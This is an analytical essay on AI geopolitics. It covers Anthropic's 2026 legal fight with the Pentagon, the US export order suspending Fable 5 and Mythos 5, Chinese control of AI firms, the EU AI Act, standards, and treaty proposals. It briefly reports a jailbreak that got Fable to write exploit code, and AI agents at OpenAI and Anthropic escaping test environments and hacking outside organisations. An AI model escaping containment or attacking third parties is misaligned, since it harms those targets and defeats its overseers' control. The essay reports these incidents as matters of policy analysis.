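Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test of what happens when a frontier AI developer refuses a government's demands. The company had willingly supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

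That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks by weapons that operate without human control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

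On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. The court later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

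Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed in early March. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. If so, Anthropic's refusal may have influenced the terms its competitor got.

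Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March, as CBS News reported, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. The government had justified the measures in a four-page memorandum, most of which it no longer defended. In the memorandum, it had wrongly assumed that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic just after announcing the ban.

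The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result on 25 September, voting two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a future version would refuse a task the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judges worried about a model shutting down during a military operation.

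Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic can't switch off a model the Pentagon already runs, but it decides how the next one behaves. Musk's control over Starlink was immediate, while a developer's control works more slowly, through training. A military that depends on regular new versions still has reason to care about that control.

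The Pentagon can currently remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It cannot bar contractors from all other dealings with Anthropic, and Trump's government-wide ban remains blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

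Anthropic has kept its two limits, and the government never carried out its threat to compel it. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, yet investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Trade associations, retired officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it. That is more resistance than a simple version of the critics' argument would predict. But Anthropic did not stop the Pentagon from getting frontier AI. Hegseth had told the company he had many other suppliers, and the OpenAI agreement showed he was right.

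### The order of 12 June 2026

The next confrontation was over who could use Anthropic's models, and this time the government was much harder to resist. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

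Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive called the treasury secretary about the jailbreak. Presidential adviser David Sacks said that the White House had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei declined.

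At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey the directive but disagreed with it. It argued the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear and fair process set out in law. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including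 a much smaller one of its own, could write the same exploit. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and SiliconANGLE notes that a team at Britain's AI Security Institute had reported more serious progress in breaking Fable's safeguards.

Critics of Anthropic's surprise fairly pointed out that the company had for months described Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. Kahn quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who said that some government will eventually believe a company that keeps calling its product a munition.

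#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, from the export regulations, covers items that might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia and certain other countries. The department had never before used either power to control worldwide access to an AI model.

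Whether it could do so depends on what counts as an export. A user of Fable sends a request and gets an answer, but never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat this as releasing the technology, since the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Officials could respond that a foreign rival can distil a model from its answers alone. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't be enough, because the regulations don't count showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

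Congress was considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later.

The process was also unusually quick. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had assessed the risk itself.

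#### How allies reacted

The order treated Britain and France the same as China. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and concluded that sovereignty now depended more on code than on cannons. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the order a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral.

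None of these governments could regain access by appealing to Anthropic, even though the company agreed that the order was wrong. The company's independence from Washington therefore helped foreign customers very little that week.

#### How the government lifted it

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable returned the next day.

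Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked more requests that were harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and compute for joint research. Some of this cooperation was already under way. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

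Anthropic's importance may have helped shorten the ban. More than 100 security researchers had objected to it, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions worries that foreign rivals would gain while a leading American model was suspended. The article treats this as outside analysis, since the government gave no such reason. Anthropic got its customers back, and the government gained a say in its future releases.

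### How other releases changed

The government's influence soon reached beyond Anthropic. On 26 June a second developer (apparently OpenAI, though Mayer Brown does not name it) announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners. The company called the limited release a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks.

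Formally, it had agreed to this voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June had called for a system in which developers could share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. But when a congressman asked Kessler how he would get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. After what happened to Fable, a developer would be unwise to ignore a government request, even if compliance is formally voluntary.

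The firms' handling of a discovery in December fits the same pattern. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that unreleased models at each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before making the announcement. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

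This was probably responsible, since publishing the methods could have helped attackers everywhere, but it also gave one government knowledge that every other government would want. Britain's cybersecurity agency got its briefing from the United States, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Anthropic and OpenAI behaved much as a national laboratory would, whereas a firm acting as an independent power might have told several governments at once or bargained over what it knew.

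The firms have not become a third power, though. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause.

### How Beijing controls its own firms

Most Chinese AI companies are also private, and they too want things their government doesn't. But Beijing can usually stop them without a public fight.

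The Chinese government established its power over private firms before the current AI boom. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market launch of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, days after he criticised them in a speech. In 2021 they fined Alibaba, his other company, about $2.8 billion. The state can also hold a small stake with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board.

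Since August 2023, China has required AI developers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The same year, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. To help build a domestic chip industry, these companies were giving up computing power they badly needed.

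Beijing's control has practical limits. The Financial Times also reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei chips, but that the company returned to Nvidia for training after persistent technical problems. Regulators reportedly let some large firms buy H200s in early 2026, presumably because those firms needed Nvidia chips too. Chinese firms can therefore change policy by showing that a rule would make them fall behind. But they have no way to refuse openly and survive, whereas Anthropic has done so with help from the American courts.

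China's companies are poor candidates for a third power. Bremmer's 2021 list of firms that rivalled states included Alibaba and Tencent, but Alibaba could not protect the stock-market launch of its affiliate Ant from Chinese regulators.

### Whether firms form a separate side

Firms pursue their own aims, but to be a separate side in the race, a firm would also need means that its home government can't take away or replace. None of the American companies discussed here had them. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic, the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's best model with one letter, and Nvidia needed government permission to sell. On this evidence, the critics are right that the government prevails in a direct conflict, and Bremmer's 2025 version of the argument describes the industry better than his 2021 version.

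Firms have the most influence when their government has not settled on a policy. In 2022 Washington had no settled policy on the use of Starlink, a private satellite network, in the war in Ukraine, so Musk set the policy himself. In 2025 the administration was divided over selling chips to China, and Huang helped the side that favored sales win. Anyone who wants to change the race through a company therefore has to act before officials take control of the issue.

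A joint refusal by several developers would be harder for the government to overcome. The government could reject Anthropic's limits because OpenAI was ready to sell, but it would have no such alternative if all the leading American developers insisted on the same limits or slowed down together. It would then have to accept their terms or force them to work. The Defense Production Act may allow it to force them, but compelling a company to hand over an existing model is much easier than making unwilling researchers build a better one.

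## The view that others can set the rules

Chip suppliers and AI companies have influence because they own things the US and Chinese governments need. A country without such assets might still govern the leading models by writing rules that their developers have to follow. It could regulate its home market, help write technical standards, or start a treaty and press others to join. Each route works only if it gives the US and Chinese governments, or their countries' AI companies, a reason to comply.

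### Rules for the European market

The usual model for the first route is the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad because firms find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can export its rules this way without using international institutions or asking other countries to cooperate. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford distinguished the de facto form, in which companies apply EU rules in all their markets, from the de jure form, in which foreign governments pass similar laws, sometimes because local companies that already comply lobby for them.

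The de facto form requires five conditions at once. The regulator needs a large consumer market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must target something that can't move elsewhere, such as consumers. The product must also be non-divisible, meaning that a company would rather make one version for the world than a separate, stricter one for Europe.

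The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the obvious test of this view. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that EU regulations bind private companies directly, and that the Act also covers foreign providers whose systems affect people in the EU. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes a model counts as one of the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

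The EU easily meets the condition on market size, with about 450 million fairly rich consumers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict a model's access to this market or fine its developer 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. A leading developer might accept such a fine in order to move fast, but losing access to Europe altogether would hurt it much more. Companies can also withhold products themselves. In 2024 Meta withheld a Llama model with image processing from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

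The EU's enforcement capacity is new and still small. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and added 38 staff to monitor developers, according to the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). On 29 August it sent binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to leading developers about security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself. But much of what it knows comes from the developers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers call for the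 EU to be able to check claims about compute use and test results.

The political will for strict rules has weakened, though less for frontier models than for other AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties on frontier developers remain in place. They include adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), but developers may do this testing themselves. The most detailed safety requirements are in a Code of Practice that binds only the companies that sign it.

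The Act targets sales in Europe, and European consumers can't easily move to a country with looser rules. To that extent it fits Bradford's fourth condition. But much of the race takes place inside the labs before anything goes on sale, and the Act exempts research. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers think the exemption covers such testing.

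The Commission may disagree. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. People familiar with the plan said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is studying the replies.

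If the exemption covers everything that happens inside a lab, a developer could keep its best model out of Europe and use it to speed up its own research, and the AI Office would have little say. The Act would then govern AI products but not the internal research that, on the dominance view, decides who wins.

### Whether developers can comply in Europe alone

Bradford says the last condition, non-divisibility, is the most important in the theory. It can have several causes. Companies can't complete a global merger in one country and abandon it in another, so the strictest competition authority prevails. Some products are technically hard to split by market, and others are cheaper to make in one version. A company may also worry that customers elsewhere will resent getting less protection than Europeans.

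The main objection to the AI Act's influence abroad is that developers can comply with it for their European customers alone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a version of this argument by a writer named Christoph. To comply with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and they saw no point in keeping a weaker set for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures. A second set of paperwork costs little compared with building the model.

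Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, since reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda, whom Schwab and colleagues also cite, thinks such changes are already required, because the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model. Signatories will follow the Code worldwide because making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

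Each argument seems right about a different part of the rules. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe will also know the results when it releases the model elsewhere, and if it retrains the model to remove such an ability, Americans will probably get the safer version too. Developers can easily vary labels, documents and many filters by country. Separating users can be hard, as Anthropic found with Fable 5 in June 2026, but the EU's rules would only require a developer to sort them by location, which AI companies do routinely.

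Even where developers behave the same way worldwide, Europe may not be the cause. California has its own law for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the leading labs already had safety policies. The EU AI Act probably adds some testing and documentation to what they would have done anyway. It is much harder to find a case where the Act has slowed a leading developer's training or made the developer give up a capability.

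The Act binds companies, not the American or Chinese governments, and it excludes systems made exclusively for military or national-security purposes. Its force depends on companies' European revenue, so it has more hold over American companies than over Chinese developers that release open-weight models and earn little in Europe. The US government can also push back. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to increase tensions.

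### What other countries have enacted

Developers would find the Act harder to avoid if many governments copied it, but few have. The think tank CEPA found two laws in Peru that echo the EU's, and similar frameworks being drafted only in Canada and Brazil. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) considers a more modest role for the Act, as one approach among several from which regulators in different countries can learn.

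Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, and coded the provisions in their laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, test models, prohibit dangerous uses or capabilities, and report serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions covered at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

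The rules on testing are especially weak. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions, of which six were binding. In their detailed findings, they identify two that require a model's developer to test it, one in the EU and one in South Korea, but in their abstract they count only the EU's. Ninety provisions involve self-assessment. Most of those that name a type of test don't specify what a model must do to pass. Several countries have set up institutes to examine models, but the EU's AI Office is the only such body in the sample that can act on what it finds.

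Governments that have borrowed from the AI Act have mostly taken its rules for high-risk uses and left out those for general-purpose models. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills with compulsory testing, but none of the bills has passed. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form.

The prohibitions have a similar gap. They restrict how people use AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no way to detect a breach.

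These figures describe legal texts, and practice can be stricter. A Japanese interviewee said companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The study also derives its categories partly from the AI Act, which helps the EU score well. Even so, governments that want to set common rules for frontier developers are starting from a poor position, because their documents cover the same topics but share very few obligations that a company could break.

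### Who writes technical standards

Standards offer a quieter route. A technical standard is an agreed specification for making, testing or managing something, and most are voluntary.

The best-known AI standards come from ISO and IEC, two international bodies based in Geneva. Their members are national standards organisations, such as Britain's BSI and America's ANSI. A joint committee called SC 42 has handled AI since 2017. Each participating country has one vote, and a draft generally needs the support of two-thirds of participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against it. Kenya's vote counts as much as that of the United States, but volunteer experts write the drafts, and large companies can afford to send more of them.

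CEN and CENELEC do similar work in Europe, where a joint committee is drafting standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, so governments have a more direct role in it. Companies take part too, and Chinese firms have proposed standards for facial recognition there.

Some standards come from AI companies. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety practices.

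A standard becomes binding when someone with power over a company uses it. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. It may prove compliance another way, but that will usually be more work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, doesn't carry this presumption. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that a certificate under it can't replace conformity with the Act. Schwab and colleagues add that no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet, so frontier developers can't currently rely on the presumption for those models.

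Governments can also write standards into their contracts. Japan's rules for buying generative AI require suppliers to pass checks before release and again after a major update, but they bind only companies that sell to the state. Market pressure enforces other standards, such as Europe's GSM standard for mobile phones, because a product that can't connect to everyone else's is worth less.

International trade law adds weak pressure. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers directs members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. But the agreement covers goods, and most people use frontier AI as an online service. The WTO's appeals body also stopped functioning in 2019, so a superpower that lost a case could appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

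The clearest example of a standard changing a leading developer's conduct is the Model Context Protocol, which OpenAI adopted in March 2025 even though a direct competitor had written it. But the protocol made OpenAI's products more useful and came from an American company, so its adoption is weak evidence that a middle power could get OpenAI to accept a standard that slowed it down.

The evidence is much weaker for safety. Anthropic obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, which shows that an auditor approved its procedures for managing AI. There seems to be no public case of an ISO, European or ITU standard making a frontier developer delay a model or change how it trained one. International bodies have influenced the vocabulary of safety. For example, NIST, the American standards agency, took its definition of a safe system from an ISO/IEC document.

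Committees are also slow. An ISO standard often takes about three years, and several generations of frontier models are released and replaced in that time. A superpower has no duty to adopt the result, and its own companies will probably have helped write it. Committees may work well for settling how to run a test that everyone already wants, but they can't make an unwilling government require the test.

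### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

The most ambitious plan would have middle powers try to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, eva b writes that middle powers can't compete seriously in a race to superintelligence, and that none can stop it alone. By default, they make what the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping that it will avoid causing human extinction on the way to winning and respect their sovereignty afterward.

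The proposed coalition would therefore press every country to join a verification system that can detect dangerous AI research. Members would first restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars its members from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it.

A country that continued dangerous research outside the system would face penalties that grow with the danger, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would define the red lines and the response to each in advance. All members would act together, which would make the penalties predictable and spread any retaliation across the coalition.

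In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence, because the treaty would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. That is a large legal step. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states disagree about how far this covers attacks that have not happened yet. A treaty also can't bind countries that haven't joined it. The coalition could state its own reading of the law, but the United States and China could reject it and veto any Security Council resolution in support. The threat of force might also provoke a war, and it would be hard to believe because both countries have nuclear weapons.

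The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, nobody would have to confront a superpower. In 2025 the world's GDP was roughly $117 trillion and its population about 8.2 billion, so the signatories would need a combined GDP of about $23 trillion and about 1.65 billion people. The shares below are approximate and use market exchange rates.

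| Group | Share of output | Share of population | Meets both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| The six rich members above, plus Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| India, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia | 16% | 22% | No |
| The same six, plus Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia and Turkey | 22% | 30% | Yes |

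The population threshold is the harder one for rich countries. All the likely Western and East Asian members together have less than half the required population. India has nearly 18 percent of the world's population, so it could almost meet that threshold alone, and with the EU it would meet both. The rich countries would need several of the largest developing countries if India stayed out, and India would need most of the other big middle powers if the EU did. The thresholds don't exclude the superpowers, since China, perhaps through WAICO, could meet both with Russia, Brazil and Indonesia.

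The EU and India are therefore the simplest combination, but neither would be easy to recruit. EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in November 2025. Deccan Herald reports that he wanted AI systems that affect people's lives or security to be responsible and auditable. But a government that supports audits may not want to stop the development of superintelligence, let alone embargo the United States over it.

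The thresholds are also a poor measure of leverage. The EU and India would control ASML's lithography machines but none of the leading makers of AI chips or high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan has about 0.3 percent of the world's population and less than 1 percent of world output, yet its membership would make the export controls far stronger. Under the trade limits, members would also lose the access to American models that many middle powers are trying to secure.

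Under this plan, a superpower would comply because the losses from staying out would become too great. Each new member would worsen the outsiders' position, and one superpower might eventually join to isolate the other. According to the proposal itself, this depends on timing. A government that believes superintelligence is close may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of permanent dominance, and even complete isolation might not change its mind. The penalties would therefore work best early, when fewer governments would see a reason to impose them.

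### Starting from Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, wants an international agreement that starts with the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition governed by an Executive Council with those two countries as its first members. They estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the agreement would eventually have to cover everyone.

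The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model needs extra supervision. DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, would be illegal to train again. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise keep improving their models without using more compute.

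Inspectors would enforce the limits by finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones and monitoring how their owners use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At half their rated speed for 8-bit operations, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a modest model undetected, but training a prohibited one would take years.

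MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes procedures for settling disputes and for orderly withdrawal. Like the middle-power plan, the draft includes sanctions and, as a last resort, force. It recognises a right to conduct narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

The two plans are fairly compatible. The middle-power treaty would use a verification system like MIRI's, and it mainly adds a way to press the superpowers into accepting one. MIRI assumes that they will want an agreement once they understand the danger. Each would then comply because it could check on the other and because cheating would end the deal. No one else could force them to comply, though together they could put great pressure on other states. Other states with leverage over AI development might later join the Council, but at first they would mostly follow rules that Washington and Beijing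 had made. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

Belfield suggests a milder incentive, a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries with certified safety rules could import the most advanced chips. This could work on almost any country that buys chips from abroad, but it would do little to restrain the United States, whose companies design them.

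### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get both superpowers to agree without threatening either. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain would seek during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

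10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

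The list is much less demanding than either treaty. It sets no limit on training and includes no penalties. G20 leaders work by consensus and their declarations aren't legally binding, so the United States or China could refuse to sign, or sign and do nothing.

Trump has already rejected the idea that others can set the rules. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That month, under the American presidency of the G20, the group produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which emphasises productivity and industrial growth. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* recounts that the United States had skipped the Johannesburg summit a year earlier and declined to join its declaration.

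Supporters can point to the G20's record of agreement. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports an analysis of 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no language of racing or rivalry when discussing AI. This shows that governments with very different systems can agree on a text. But the United States imposed its chip controls on China during the same period, so the cooperative language evidently did not restrain the rivalry.

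Britain's best asset is probably its expertise. The AI Security Institute has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, and it tests frontier models that companies choose to submit. If other governments adopted its tests, developers might find it convenient to use them everywhere. Britain has offered the institute's help to other countries and to the companies. But the institute has no statutory power, so a developer that dislikes its methods can stop cooperating.

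American politics could also become more favourable. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Congress could write some of Burnham's principles into American law, which would bind the leading developers far more firmly than a G20 declaration. But Trump could veto such a law, and he will still be president when the leaders meet in Manchester. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until that summit to act.

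## How much it costs to be months behind the leading models

Much of the disagreement between these five views is about how useful a slightly worse model is. If a model six months behind the best can do nearly everything a hospital or a ministry needs, losing access to the best American models is a nuisance, and quite a few countries and companies can afford to compete. If it can't, only the owners of the best models have real power, and everyone else has to bargain with them or try to build a frontier lab.

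### Four scenarios

Winter-Levy and two colleagues describe four possible futures, including Chokepoint World, that differ in the size of the frontier premium (the best models' advantage over cheap or open ones) and in how fast the best models improve. The names of the other three suggest where they fall on these two variables, and the variables suggest what each future would mean for a third country.

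| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What a third country would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Something the United States can't do without, to trade for access |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A contract or alliance that puts it in a high tier, with time to negotiate one |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Quick reform of its companies and public services, because its rivals can get similar models |
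| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Skill at using AI that it can buy from many suppliers |

Chokepoint World would arrive only if huge amounts of compute keep producing much better models, the American labs stop others from distilling those models and keep their methods secret, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The gap with China would then widen quickly. Winter-Levy and colleagues add that the speed of progress and the length of the lead are linked, because reliance on compute could increase both. A country therefore shouldn't treat the four scenarios as equally likely, or expect to stay in one of them.

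A small premium would not necessarily let many countries compete. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) uses a different grid, based on whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to make them. In its "Brent Crude AI" scenario, buyers can switch between models as easily as between barrels of oil, but only giant companies can afford to produce them. Dependence would be fairly mild in that world, but there would still be no room for a third competitor.

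### What researchers have measured

Researchers usually estimate the gap by taking the follower's best model and finding when the leaders first had one as good. They compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and often combine the results into a single score.

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own set of tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent blogger scaling01 (2026), applies Epoch's method to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

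| Source | Models compared with the leaders | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
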